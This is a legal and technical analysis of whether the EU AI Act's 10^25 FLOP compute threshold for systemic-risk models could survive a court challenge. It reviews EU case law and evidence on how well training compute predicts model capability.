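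The remaining way to challenge the threshold is through a private dispute. A customer whose contract promises compliance with all the Act's duties might refuse to pay because the provider had not evaluated its model. Or a competitor might sue under a national law that treats breaches of regulation as unfair competition. The provider could argue in its defence that the threshold is invalid, and the judge could refer the question to the Court of Justice. That court refuses to answer questions from staged cases, so the dispute would have to be genuine, and a provider could hardly plan on one arising.

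### Suspending the duties while a case is pending

Bringing an action does not suspend the decision. A provider that wants relief before judgment must apply for it separately and show that its case is at least arguable and that the matter is urgent, meaning that the provider itself will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge may also weigh the interests on both sides.

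Anyone asking a court to lift a health measure is at a serious disadvantage. In 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance refused Pfizer's request to suspend the virginiamycin ban. The title of the court's press release gave the reason, which was that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health. Pfizer appealed and lost that November. Invoking public health does not always settle the matter, however. In a dispute over the withdrawal of certain medicines, the judge held that he still had to examine the facts.

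Amazon did better at first. It asked the General Court to suspend its new duties to offer recommendations that did not rely on profiling its users and to publish the advertising archive. In September 2023 the court's president suspended only the duty to publish the archive. The Commission appealed, and on 27 March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the Commission had not had a chance to answer some of Amazon's main arguments. He then decided the application himself.

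Amazon met the first two conditions but lost on the balance of interests. Its challenge to the archive was serious enough to need full examination, and publication would probably cause irreparable harm, because nobody could identify everyone who had read its business secrets or calculate the loss. But advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, and it had not shown that the archive threatened its existence or long-term development. A suspension might delay achieving the DSA's aims for years and would treat Amazon differently from rival platforms with the same status.

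An AI provider would probably have more trouble showing irreparable harm than Amazon did. The Article 55 duties mostly cost money, and the courts do not normally regard financial loss as irreparable if it can be calculated and compensated later. The provider can document what it spends on evaluations and security work. It has to report incidents to the AI Office but, unlike Amazon, does not have to publish its secrets. Even if the provider did show irreparable harm, the Commission could cite public safety, as in *Pfizer*, and the need to treat competitors alike.

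The chances would be better if a small company could show that the duties would bankrupt it, or if a provider wanted to stop the Commission from publishing confidential details on the list. They would also be better against an order to withdraw a model from the market, which would do more immediate damage than the classification.

Suspending the Commission's rejection of a rebuttal would not lift the provider's duties, because they already applied while the Commission was considering the rebuttal. For this reason, EU judges do not usually suspend refusals. The provider would have to ask for a different order under Article 279 TFEU, perhaps one forbidding the Commission to enforce Article 55 until the judgment, and would still have to meet the same conditions as for a suspension.

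### What annulment would change

An annulled decision is normally void from the day the Commission adopted it, and the Commission must take the steps the judgment requires. If a model below the threshold has systemic-risk status only because the Commission designated it, annulment removes that status and the duties that come with it. In the Amazon order, the Vice-President assumed that Amazon would no longer have to keep the archive if it won its main case. The Commission could designate the model again if it corrected the error. For example, if the court found that the Commission had ignored a relevant benchmark, the Commission could consider that benchmark and reach the same conclusion.

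If the court annulled the Commission's rejection of a provider's rebuttal, a model over the threshold would most likely stay classified. Its status comes from Article 51, not from the rejection, so annulment would only make the rebuttal pending again. The Commission would then make a new decision, which might also go against the provider. The Commission takes the view that the provider's duties continue until it accepts the rebuttal.

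When the European Commission rejects a provider's arguments under Article 52(3), the more natural reading is that the model keeps a systemic-risk status it already had. Article 51(1) requires the classification of any model with high-impact capabilities, and Article 52(1) requires providers to notify before there is any rebuttal to reject. A provider could argue instead that the rejection creates the status, because the text published by the Commission provides that the model "shall be considered" to be one with systemic risk when the arguments are rejected. On that reading, if a court annulled the rejection, the model would lose the status. No court has ruled on this question.

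The outcome would differ if the provider won a plea of illegality against Article 51(2). Without the presumption, the Commission could not rely on compute alone. It would have to show from other evidence that the model had high-impact capabilities, or designate it under Annex XIII. Until then, the provider would have a strong argument that the duties did not apply.

Annulling a fine gives the provider its money back but does not necessarily affect the model's systemic-risk status. If the court cancelled the fine because the provider had not been negligent, the duties attached to that status would continue.

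If the General Court annuls a regulation, the regulation stays in force until the time for an appeal has passed or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal. A delegated act changing the threshold would probably be a regulation. The makers of titanium dioxide won in November 2022 but had to wait until August 2025 for the annulment to take effect. The annulment of a decision takes effect at once, even if the Commission appeals.

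Winning also does not reimburse the provider for evaluations it has paid for. To recover that money, it would have to bring a separate action for damages and show that the Commission committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law. An ordinary mistake about a difficult technical question would probably not qualify.

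## Challenging the compute threshold itself

A provider that challenges a designation or a rejected rebuttal in court can use a plea of illegality to argue that Article 51(2), which contains the presumption, is invalid. The judges would then want to know what the Parliament and the Council knew when they set the threshold at 10^25. The public record contains little about this.

### Where the number came from

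The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by risk but had no tier for powerful general-purpose models. The accompanying impact assessment therefore did not cover whether the EU needed such a tier or where it should begin.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the proposal was already going through the legislature. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that such large models led lawmakers to add a parallel set of rules. (Amazon and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to their project.) The Council's position of December 2022 covered general-purpose AI systems but left most of the details to a later Commission measure. The Parliament's position of June 2023 imposed duties on the providers of all "foundation models", whatever their size. Neither used a compute threshold. The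 10^25 threshold emerged from closed negotiations between the institutions, which ended in a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Act the following spring, apparently without publishing any impact assessment of the new systemic-risk tier.

The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. In late 2024 it estimated that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and said only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. It wrote only that the most advanced models "may" pose systemic risks, including new ones, because they push the state of the art. Around the time of the political agreement, it had argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough.

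These reasons support putting a threshold near the frontier. They support 10^25 in particular mainly because GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, was probably trained with slightly more compute than that. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

The legislature had some evidence to draw on. Researchers had published studies of how models improve with more compute, and in November 2023 the EU and more than 25 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. But no public document seems to derive the 10^25 threshold from this evidence. The Commission said in its late-2024 answers that its Joint Research Centre was still studying how to classify models with systemic risk. A provider would certainly quote this, because the threshold was already law by then.

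It could also cite *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), which finds no specific method for calculating risk in any document from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. That paper mainly concerns AI systems, but the Commission had at least done an impact assessment for those, which it had not done for models.

### A fuel limit that nobody had independently assessed

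The closest precedent is *Afton*, which concerned an EU directive limiting the fuel additive MMT. The limit was 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The Commission had neither proposed a limit nor considered one in its impact assessment. The Parliament's environment committee had wanted a complete ban but gave no scientific basis for it. Afton asked the institutions for the science behind the limit, but the documents they sent contained no scientific information about the risks of MMT.

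When the EU adopted the limit, no public or independent body had assessed the additive's effects on health. Industry had produced studies, but the Court of Justice of the European Union said their conclusions depended on whether carmakers or MMT producers had carried them out.

The Court still upheld the limit. It required the institutions to show that they had actually exercised their discretion by considering all the relevant factors (paragraph 34), and it found that they had. The Parliament's committee had held a workshop on MMT, where it heard Afton, and had considered a Canadian study by carmakers. The Council pointed to earlier studies and a scientists' declaration on the toxicity of metals. All of this was public, so the Court did not accept that the legislature had ignored it, even though nobody had sent it to Afton.

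Afton also complained that the level of the limit had no scientific basis. The Court answered in paragraph 66 that, because the nature of the harm was uncertain, there could be no more precise information for setting the level. An EU lawyer could rely heavily on that reasoning to defend the 10^25 threshold. The judgment also relaxes *Pfizer*'s requirement of an expert assessment. The Court repeated that precaution requires a comprehensive assessment based on the most reliable data, but accepted a collection of conflicting studies instead.

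One way the provider can distinguish *Afton* is by pointing out that the MMT limit was temporary. The directive told the Commission to develop a test method, report by the end of 2012 and revise the limit according to the results, and the Court relied on this when it found the limit proportionate. The AI Act has no such programme or deadline.

The other difference is that a limit on MMT in fuel reduces exposure to MMT, so it reduces the possible harm even if it is set a little too high or too low. By itself, a compute threshold only selects the models whose providers have extra duties, so it selects the wrong models if it is set in the wrong place.

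The institutions would reply that selecting the wrong model does limited damage, because the provider can submit a rebuttal and keep selling the model in the meantime. Afton, by contrast, had no procedure for showing that its product was harmless, and claimed that the limit amounted to a ban.

### The nicotine limit

In *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2016), the European Court of Justice followed *Afton*. A 2014 directive had limited the liquid in e-cigarettes to 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre. Pillbox, a British e-cigarette seller, objected that nobody had assessed the impact of the directive's e-cigarette rules, which differed from the Commission's original proposal. The Court agreed about the facts but held that an impact assessment does not bind the Parliament or the Council. They may adopt a different measure, even a more onerous one (paragraph 65).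 The institutions had also met the industry, scientists, consumer groups and World Health Organization experts during the procedure.

Pillbox also attacked the figure of 20, which the EU had justified by comparison with the nicotine a smoker gets from an ordinary cigarette. Pillbox argued that the figure on a cigarette packet refers to nicotine that reaches the smoker's bloodstream, while the new limit refers to nicotine in the liquid.

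The Court did not decide who was right about this, because the legislature had also relied on other evidence. Nicotine can cause poisoning, and most e-cigarettes on the EU market contained less than 30 milligrams per millilitre. Pillbox itself had written to the Parliament that someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day needs a concentration of 18 to 24. Manufacturers could still sell stronger liquids under the rules for medicines or medical devices.

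A numerical threshold can therefore be lawful even if the EU's stated reason for it is doubtful. If a provider showed that compute is a poor measure of capability, the institutions could reply that they also wanted a clear test that companies can apply before training and that spares small developers. They could also quote the industry, as the Court did with Pillbox's letter. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

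However, the evidence about the market and Pillbox's letter both pointed to a limit near 20 milligrams. A general warning about advanced AI is a reason to have a threshold, but it is as compatible with 10^24 or 10^26 as with 10^25. The provider should therefore concentrate on challenging the number and spend little time disputing that AI can be dangerous.

In *Pillbox 38*, the Court of Justice assessed the health risks using a WHO report from September 2014, five months after the EU adopted the directive. The Court may therefore be less strict than *Alpharma* about later evidence when it confirms a danger that the legislature already suspected. If so, the incidents of 2026 could help the EU a little.

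### The cotton subsidy

A provider challenging the threshold would most like to repeat Spain's success in *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), in which the European Court of Justice annulled the Council's 2004 reform of EU cotton subsidies. The reform kept 35% of the old aid for farmers who went on growing cotton and moved the rest into a general payment. The 35% was supposed to keep the crop profitable enough to survive.

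The Council had based the figure on a Commission study of how profitable cotton would be under the new scheme. The study left out fixed labour costs, such as the work of farmers and their families. Nobody had examined how the reform would affect ginning plants either, although cotton has little value before processing and farmers cannot transport it far. The European Court of Justice's press release *The Court of Justice annuls the new support scheme for cotton* (2006) adds that the Council and the Commission could not disprove Spain's claim that cotton would become unprofitable once these labour costs were included.

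The Council lost because it could not show that it had considered all the relevant factors when it chose 35%, so the Court could not check that choice. Spain did not have to show what the right percentage was.

A provider could ask the Parliament and the Council to do the same for the 10^25 threshold. It could take the relevant factors from Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria the Commission should consider before designating a model. As Hacker and colleagues point out, only one of those criteria relates to compute, yet the presumption rests on compute alone. The provider could add that researchers knew by 2023 that better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and that this would soon affect any fixed threshold.

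The institutions could reasonably reply that the facts missing from the cotton study were ordinary ones the Commission could have found out, whereas nobody could have looked up the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The Council had also aimed at a definite result, the survival of cotton growing, which its own study did not support. Annex XIII arguably shows that the legislature considered the other factors and left the Commission to weigh them case by case. Article 51(3) mentions better algorithms as a reason to change the threshold, so the legislature had evidently thought about them too.

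Some omissions are excusable because of when the Act was written. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the Act attaches no duties to inference compute, the computation a model does while answering a question. More inference compute can make a model considerably more capable, but this became widely known only when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, after the Act had entered into force.

The provider also should not rely on the Act's failure to explain why it chose this particular threshold. The Court held in the cotton case that a general measure need not give specific reasons for each technical choice if its essential objective is clear, and Recital 111 makes the threshold's objective clear enough. The provider has to argue that the institutions did not do the work needed to set the threshold, and the missing explanation is at most evidence of that.

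Although Spain won, the Court kept the effects of the cotton scheme in place until the EU adopted a new one. Three ginning companies later sued for compensation and lost because they had not shown that the unlawful scheme caused their losses, according to a press release from the European Court of Justice (2010).

### Firearms and the missing impact assessment

*Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019) concerned a directive for which the Commission had done no impact assessment. The Commission proposed stricter firearms rules on 18 November 2015, five days after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and the resulting directive banned most civilians from owning certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech government argued that without an impact assessment the EU could not have known whether the bans were proportionate.

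The Court of Justice dismissed the action. It held that the institutions' 2016 agreement on better law-making does not oblige them to carry out an impact assessment in every case. Omitting one does not breach proportionality if the legislature is in a particular situation that requires it to do so and has enough information from other sources. In this case, the legislature had an evaluation of the existing firearms directive and several studies.

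A provider could argue that the AI Act meets neither condition. The arrival of ChatGPT was not an emergency like the Paris attacks, and the negotiators had a year between its release and the political agreement. The firearms studies examined rules that had been in force for decades, whereas nobody had experience of regulating models by compute. In the 2016 agreement, the Parliament and the Council also committed to assessing the impact of their substantial amendments, and adding a whole chapter on general-purpose models was surely substantial.

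The agreement, however, requires this only when the two institutions consider it appropriate and necessary. The institutions could also argue that the Czech case is the wrong comparison, because the Commission did carry out an impact assessment for the AI Act and the legislature then went beyond it, as in *Afton* and *Pillbox 38*. The Court did not ask for a special reason for omitting a second assessment in either of those cases. The institutions are probably right about this, so the provider would do better to concentrate on the sufficient-information condition, which in practice requires much the same as the cotton judgment.

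### Would another number have done as well?

In October 2023, six weeks before the EU's political agreement, the United States introduced a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in an order it has since revoked. A provider might argue that neither figure can have much scientific basis if two governments looked at the same technology at the same time and chose figures ten times apart.

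This objection has some merit, but courts rarely annul a number because a different one would have been defensible. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour does not become arbitrary just because another country chose 60. EU judges ask whether the legislature's choice is manifestly inappropriate for its objective. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations might have covered no existing model, so the EU had a fairly good reason to set a lower one if it wanted the duties to apply to GPT-4 and its rivals.

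*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a more useful criticism, which is that the threshold rests on unverified assumptions that it separates riskier models from less risky ones and will continue to do so. Meyers and his co-authors also doubt whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for judging a model's risk. But an unverified assumption is not necessarily a manifest error. The provider would have to show that the assumption was plainly unreasonable in 2024, which depends on the technical evidence about compute.

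The provider could also claim unequal treatment. EU law forbids the legislature to treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing components of existing ones. A provider whose model is just over the 10^25 threshold might therefore have duties that a rival with an equally capable model does not.

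Afton tried a similar argument about another manganese additive that the directive did not limit. It failed because Afton could not disprove the institutions' claim that nobody used or imported that additive in the EU. An AI provider could probably name a real rival on the EU market. The Commission would answer that any clear line separates some very similar cases, and that it can designate the rival's model. That answer would be more persuasive if the Commission had publicly designated any model.

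### Keeping the number up to date

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but sets no formula or timetable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

The main political pressure has also been to raise the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (July 2025), Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher well known for warning about the technology's dangers, and other experts also supported revising the threshold. They wanted a rebuttal mechanism too, presumably broader than the one already in Article 52(2). The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold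 out of its wider reform of digital rules.

Whether to change the threshold was still undecided in 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which is a little awkward because better criteria would reduce the Act's dependence on compute. In April, Bertuzzi noted that experts and EU governments had urged an update. By late November, the Commission did not appear to have published a delegated act changing the threshold.

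An outdated threshold does not necessarily make Article 51(2) invalid. In 2024, the relevant date, the threshold caught only a few models. A provider could cite *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), which concerned the compulsory slaughter of cattle that had grown up with an animal infected with BSE. The Court of Justice said that the institutions must have the rules amended when new information changes the perception of a risk or shows that less restrictive measures would contain it. But it upheld the slaughter rule. The judgment better supports a claim that the Commission should update the threshold than a claim that the legislature should never have set it.

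The Commission's inaction weakens the comparison with *Afton*. The Court accepted the MMT limit partly because the EU would revise it as knowledge improved. If the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25 for years while frontier models are trained with far more compute, the power to revise it becomes a less convincing reason to accept its weak basis.

### Could anyone sue over the delay?

The main precedent is *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14). A 2012 regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect sprays, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria by 13 December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, explaining that its draft criteria had been criticised and that it wanted to assess their impact first.

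Sweden brought an action for failure to act, supported by several other member states, the Parliament and the Council. The General Court ruled in Sweden's favour in December 2015. It held that the Commission had a clear, precise and unconditional duty to adopt the criteria for biocides by a set date, and that the regulation did not make this duty depend on an impact assessment. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

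France or Germany could bring the same kind of action over the compute threshold. But the biocides regulation gave the Commission a fixed date to act, while the AI Act requires it to act only "when necessary", which is mainly for the Commission to judge. It could reply that the science is still developing, or that a higher threshold would exempt models that should still be supervised.

A member state could use the Commission's own account of the threshold against it. The Commission has written that it may update the figure so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". If tens of models exceed the threshold, it arguably no longer does. The member state could ask the Commission why, by its own standard, an update is not yet necessary, and a court might at least expect a reasoned answer. If the Commission gave no answer, the General Court could rule against it. A clear and reasoned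 refusal would probably end the failure to act. The member state would then have to seek annulment of the refusal, which the court would review only for manifest error.

A company would have more difficulty. It can sue over a failure to act only if the missing measure would have been addressed to it or concerned it in much the same way as an action for annulment requires. A provider with a model at 3 × 10^25 could argue that raising the threshold to 10^26 would directly free it from the duties. The Commission could reply that an update might not help the provider, since it could instead set the threshold at 2 × 10^25 or add a benchmark that the model also meets. No court seems to have decided a comparable case. Even if the company won, Article 51(2) would remain valid until the Commission changed it.

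### Would the threshold survive?

The compute threshold would probably survive a legal challenge. The Court upheld the legislation in *Afton*, *Pillbox 38* and the Czech case, and two of those measures contained a number that the Commission had not assessed in advance. The Court is similarly lenient when challengers want stricter rules. In a case about pesticides, it found no manifest error in approval procedures that rely mostly on studies from the companies seeking approval, according to Steptoe's *The Court of Justice of the EU rules that the pre-market approval*. That ruling also helps to defend a law under which AI providers assess their own models. As a rough guess, the threshold would have an 80 to 90% chance of surviving if the Court had to rule on it. The judges might prefer to annul the Commission's decision for a narrower reason, such as a benchmark the Commission had ignored,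 without ruling on the threshold.

The strongest argument against the threshold, drawn from the cotton case, is that the Parliament and the Council cannot show how they arrived at 10^25. Judges would be reluctant to decide how well compute predicts capability, and they could accept this argument without doing so. It is easier to prove that the number is out of date, but that is mostly a complaint about the Commission.

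Before relying on the cotton argument, a provider should ask for the negotiating documents from 2023. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court held that the Parliament could not keep such documents secret merely because negotiations were ongoing, and the negotiations on the AI Act ended long ago. The documents might contain a table of existing models with their estimated compute, and a note explaining why the negotiators set the threshold just below GPT-4. Those would probably defeat the argument. If the documents show only that one side wanted a lower figure and the other a higher one, the provider has a real case. However, the Court upheld the MMT limit after the Parliament's committee had asked for a ban and the Commission for no limit.

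## How well training compute predicts a model's capabilities

Article 51(2) depends on the factual assumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities near the frontier. A court reviewing the threshold, or a decision based on it, would want to know how often this is true. Training compute was a fairly good guide to which models were near the frontier when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, but 10^25 has since become a much worse threshold.

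### Scaling laws

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Researchers call its average error the loss, and the loss falls predictably as developers use more compute:

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated b at about 0.05. With that value, using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

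This is good evidence that much larger training runs produce better models. But the curve is smooth, with no sudden change at 10^25 operations. With the same methods, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have a loss only about 1% lower than one trained with 9 × 10^24.

A model can also predict text well without being able to do a particular task. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. This is a problem for a rule about systemic risk, because the capabilities people worry about are particular tasks, such as planning a cyberattack.

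### The Joint Research Centre's studies

The study by Erben and his co-authors is one of six external studies on general-purpose models that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, released in October 2025. The centre had recruited 15 outside experts in 2024 and worked closely with the AI Office. The studies do not bind the Commission, and each carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The editors concede that scientists have not yet reached a clear consensus on these questions.

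Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best proxy available before a model's release. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against the chips used without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, measuring it also directs regulators' attention to the developers with the most resources. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

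For this purpose, they think 10^25 is too low. They recommend 10^26, because the current threshold catches too many models, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks". They want the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it catches, what recent models can do and how much more efficient training has become. (Elsewhere in the study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would be more demanding still.)

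They also reply to the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who objected that neither 10^25 nor the American figure of 10^26 had a clear scientific justification. They defend the method of selecting the top models, but not either number, and write only that the EU "likely" chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. If experts working with the AI Office had to guess, this slightly strengthens the argument from the cotton case that nobody can show how the legislature arrived at the number.

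### Errors in the count

Providers can estimate compute from chip time or from the model's size and training data. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. According to earlier research, they usually differ by at most a factor of about two. The average difference exceeds the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts, so a careful provider could get results on both sides of the threshold, such as 8 × 10^24 from one method and 1.12 × 10^25 from the other. Erben and colleagues propose reporting both results and using their geometric mean, which in this example is about 9.5 × 10^24.

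Errors of this size are a poor argument against having a threshold, since they affect only the models close to it.

Outsiders have more trouble estimating training compute. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, sometimes estimates the figure from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. If the Commission relied on such an estimate to designate a model that its provider had failed to notify, the designation could easily be wrong.

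### Small models that beat large ones

The best evidence against the proxy comes from comparing models whose compute is known fairly well. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the six studies, tested 33 models on general knowledge, graduate-level science, hard mathematics and programming. It combined the results into one score, with zero set at the models' average.

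| Model | Training compute (operations) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 7 × 10^23 | −1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 6 × 10^24 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 |

The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except the one for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from applying the usual formula to the 37 billion parameters the model uses per token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens.

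Ranking Meta's three Llama models by training compute puts them in the correct order, but this fails when other companies' models are included. Qwen2.5-72B used about a fifth of the compute of the largest Llama and scored higher, and DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth and scored higher still. Both came out a few months after Llama 3.1, so their developers had slightly newer methods. Of these three models, the presumption applies only to the largest Llama, which scored lowest. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest of all, and Epoch AI thinks it is probably below the threshold because it is small.

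A court shouldn't put too much weight on this table. Hobbhahn and colleagues call it a proof of concept with many known failures. It shows Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, narrowly beating OpenAI's o1-preview at hard mathematics, which can hardly be right. The team estimated a few missing results, and this may be one of them. But the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama is large and agrees with what researchers know about how developers get more from less compute.

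### Why the link has weakened

Much of the improvement in capabilities now comes from post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of post-training added only about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training, and the model's reasoning improved out of proportion to the compute used.

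Small models can benefit a great deal too. In one experiment the study cites, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% by adding about 2% to its training compute. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test. According to the study, however, such small models still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across different subjects. Since the Act is about general-purpose models, this limitation is a reason to keep some role for compute.

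Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capabilities, because the Commission lets providers leave the parent model's training out of the count. The study excludes it too, partly because nobody knows how to calculate how much of the parent's compute a small model has benefited from.

The count also leaves out inference compute. A model that is well behind the frontier when it answers quickly may come close to it by generating a hundred answers and keeping the best one. Erben and his co-authors exclude inference compute from the threshold because most of it is used after the provider has released the model.

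More compute does not guarantee a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train. GPT-5 followed in August and was more capable, but Epoch AI has since concluded that it probably used less compute. OpenAI appears to have concentrated on post-training a smaller model, which Epoch AI expected to be temporary. Both models probably used more than 10^25 operations, so the threshold would still have covered them. The greater concern is that developers could keep improving existing models through post-training that takes little compute. According to the Joint Research Centre study, compute thresholds would then stop working. The study found no sign of this in its data, but GPT-5 might be an early one.

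### An example with efficiency gains

Better data and algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this amount had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The rate for frontier models is very uncertain because measuring it would require expensive training runs.

Take a capability that required 10^25 operations in June 2024. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then two and a half years later, in December 2026, the same capability requires:

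10^25 ÷ 3^2.5 ≈ 6 × 10^23

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, slightly faster than that range, it requires:

10^25 ÷ 6^2.5 ≈ 1 × 10^23

So a developer could now match the capability of a 2024 model trained with the threshold amount of compute using about 6% of that compute, or about 1% at the faster rate. If the EU was right to worry about that capability in 2024, the presumption now fails to cover some models that have it.

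The threshold also covers models that are no longer advanced, because the largest training runs have grown. The largest in Epoch AI's data up to June 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, or five times the threshold. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which used about 46 times the threshold. Training compute for notable models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the largest runs have kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they will reach about 7 × 10^27 operations by December 2026, or 700 times the threshold.

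A new model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP would then have used 1/700 of the compute of the largest one. Compute is growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year and takes two and a half years to grow 700-fold. The new model would therefore be about as good as the best models of mid-2024. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would be about two years behind. These figures are rough, since developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, and GPT-5 shows that a leading model need not come from one of those runs. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for a model at 10^25 FLOP to be near today's frontier.

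Because of these two effects, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same capability, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its wording favours raising the threshold and having the Commission individually designate capable models trained with little compute.

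### How many models are over the threshold?

The most recent detailed public count appears to be Epoch AI's, which runs to about mid-2025. It lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 and as speculative for ten. It inferred the compute of several others from their benchmark scores, so it would be circular for the Commission to use those models to prove that compute predicts benchmark scores.

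One of the smallest models over the threshold is Inflection-2, a 2023 model whose developer reported using 1.0 × 10^25 operations. Grok-3 used about 46 times as many. Nobody seems to have measured systematically how far the weakest models over the threshold are behind the frontier in capability, but the benchmark scores give some indication. Llama 3.1 405B, at 0.52, was much closer to the average of the 33 models tested than to the best, at 3.11, though it was only about seven months old.

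Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, but their uncertainty ranges stretched from 25 models to 2,007, too wide to help much in planning the AI Office's workload. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

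Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only temporarily. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. The middle projection for 2027 exceeds the Joint Research Centre study's target of 10 to 20 models. The higher threshold could also exclude leading models. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would not have covered GPT-4.5 in 2025.

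The Commission could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run, such as a tenth, so that it rises automatically as training runs grow. But companies could not plan around a threshold that depends on their competitors, and the largest developers could influence it by choosing what to disclose. EU judges also expect companies to be able to tell in advance which rules apply to them, and a changing threshold would make that harder.

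### Benchmarks

Benchmarks seem the obvious alternative to training compute because they test what a model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose combining each model's results on a set of benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. In their example, the reference model is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 would then count as having high-impact capabilities, and Llama 3.1 405B would not. The compute threshold gives the opposite result for all three.

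Removing any one of the four benchmarks hardly changed the ranking, so the method doesn't depend much on a single test. But the tests do have to be run properly. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, finished third from last because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. The paper suggests saving money by excluding any model that scores below 65% on the general-knowledge test. R1 scored 50% in the paper's faulty run, so this rule would have excluded it at the first step.

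Developers could also deliberately train a model to score badly, although a poor published score would put off customers. And benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right. The paper says this had probably already happened to the programming test, and recommends updating the tests and the reference model every six months. That may be optimistic, because the Commission has so far not kept even a single number up to date.

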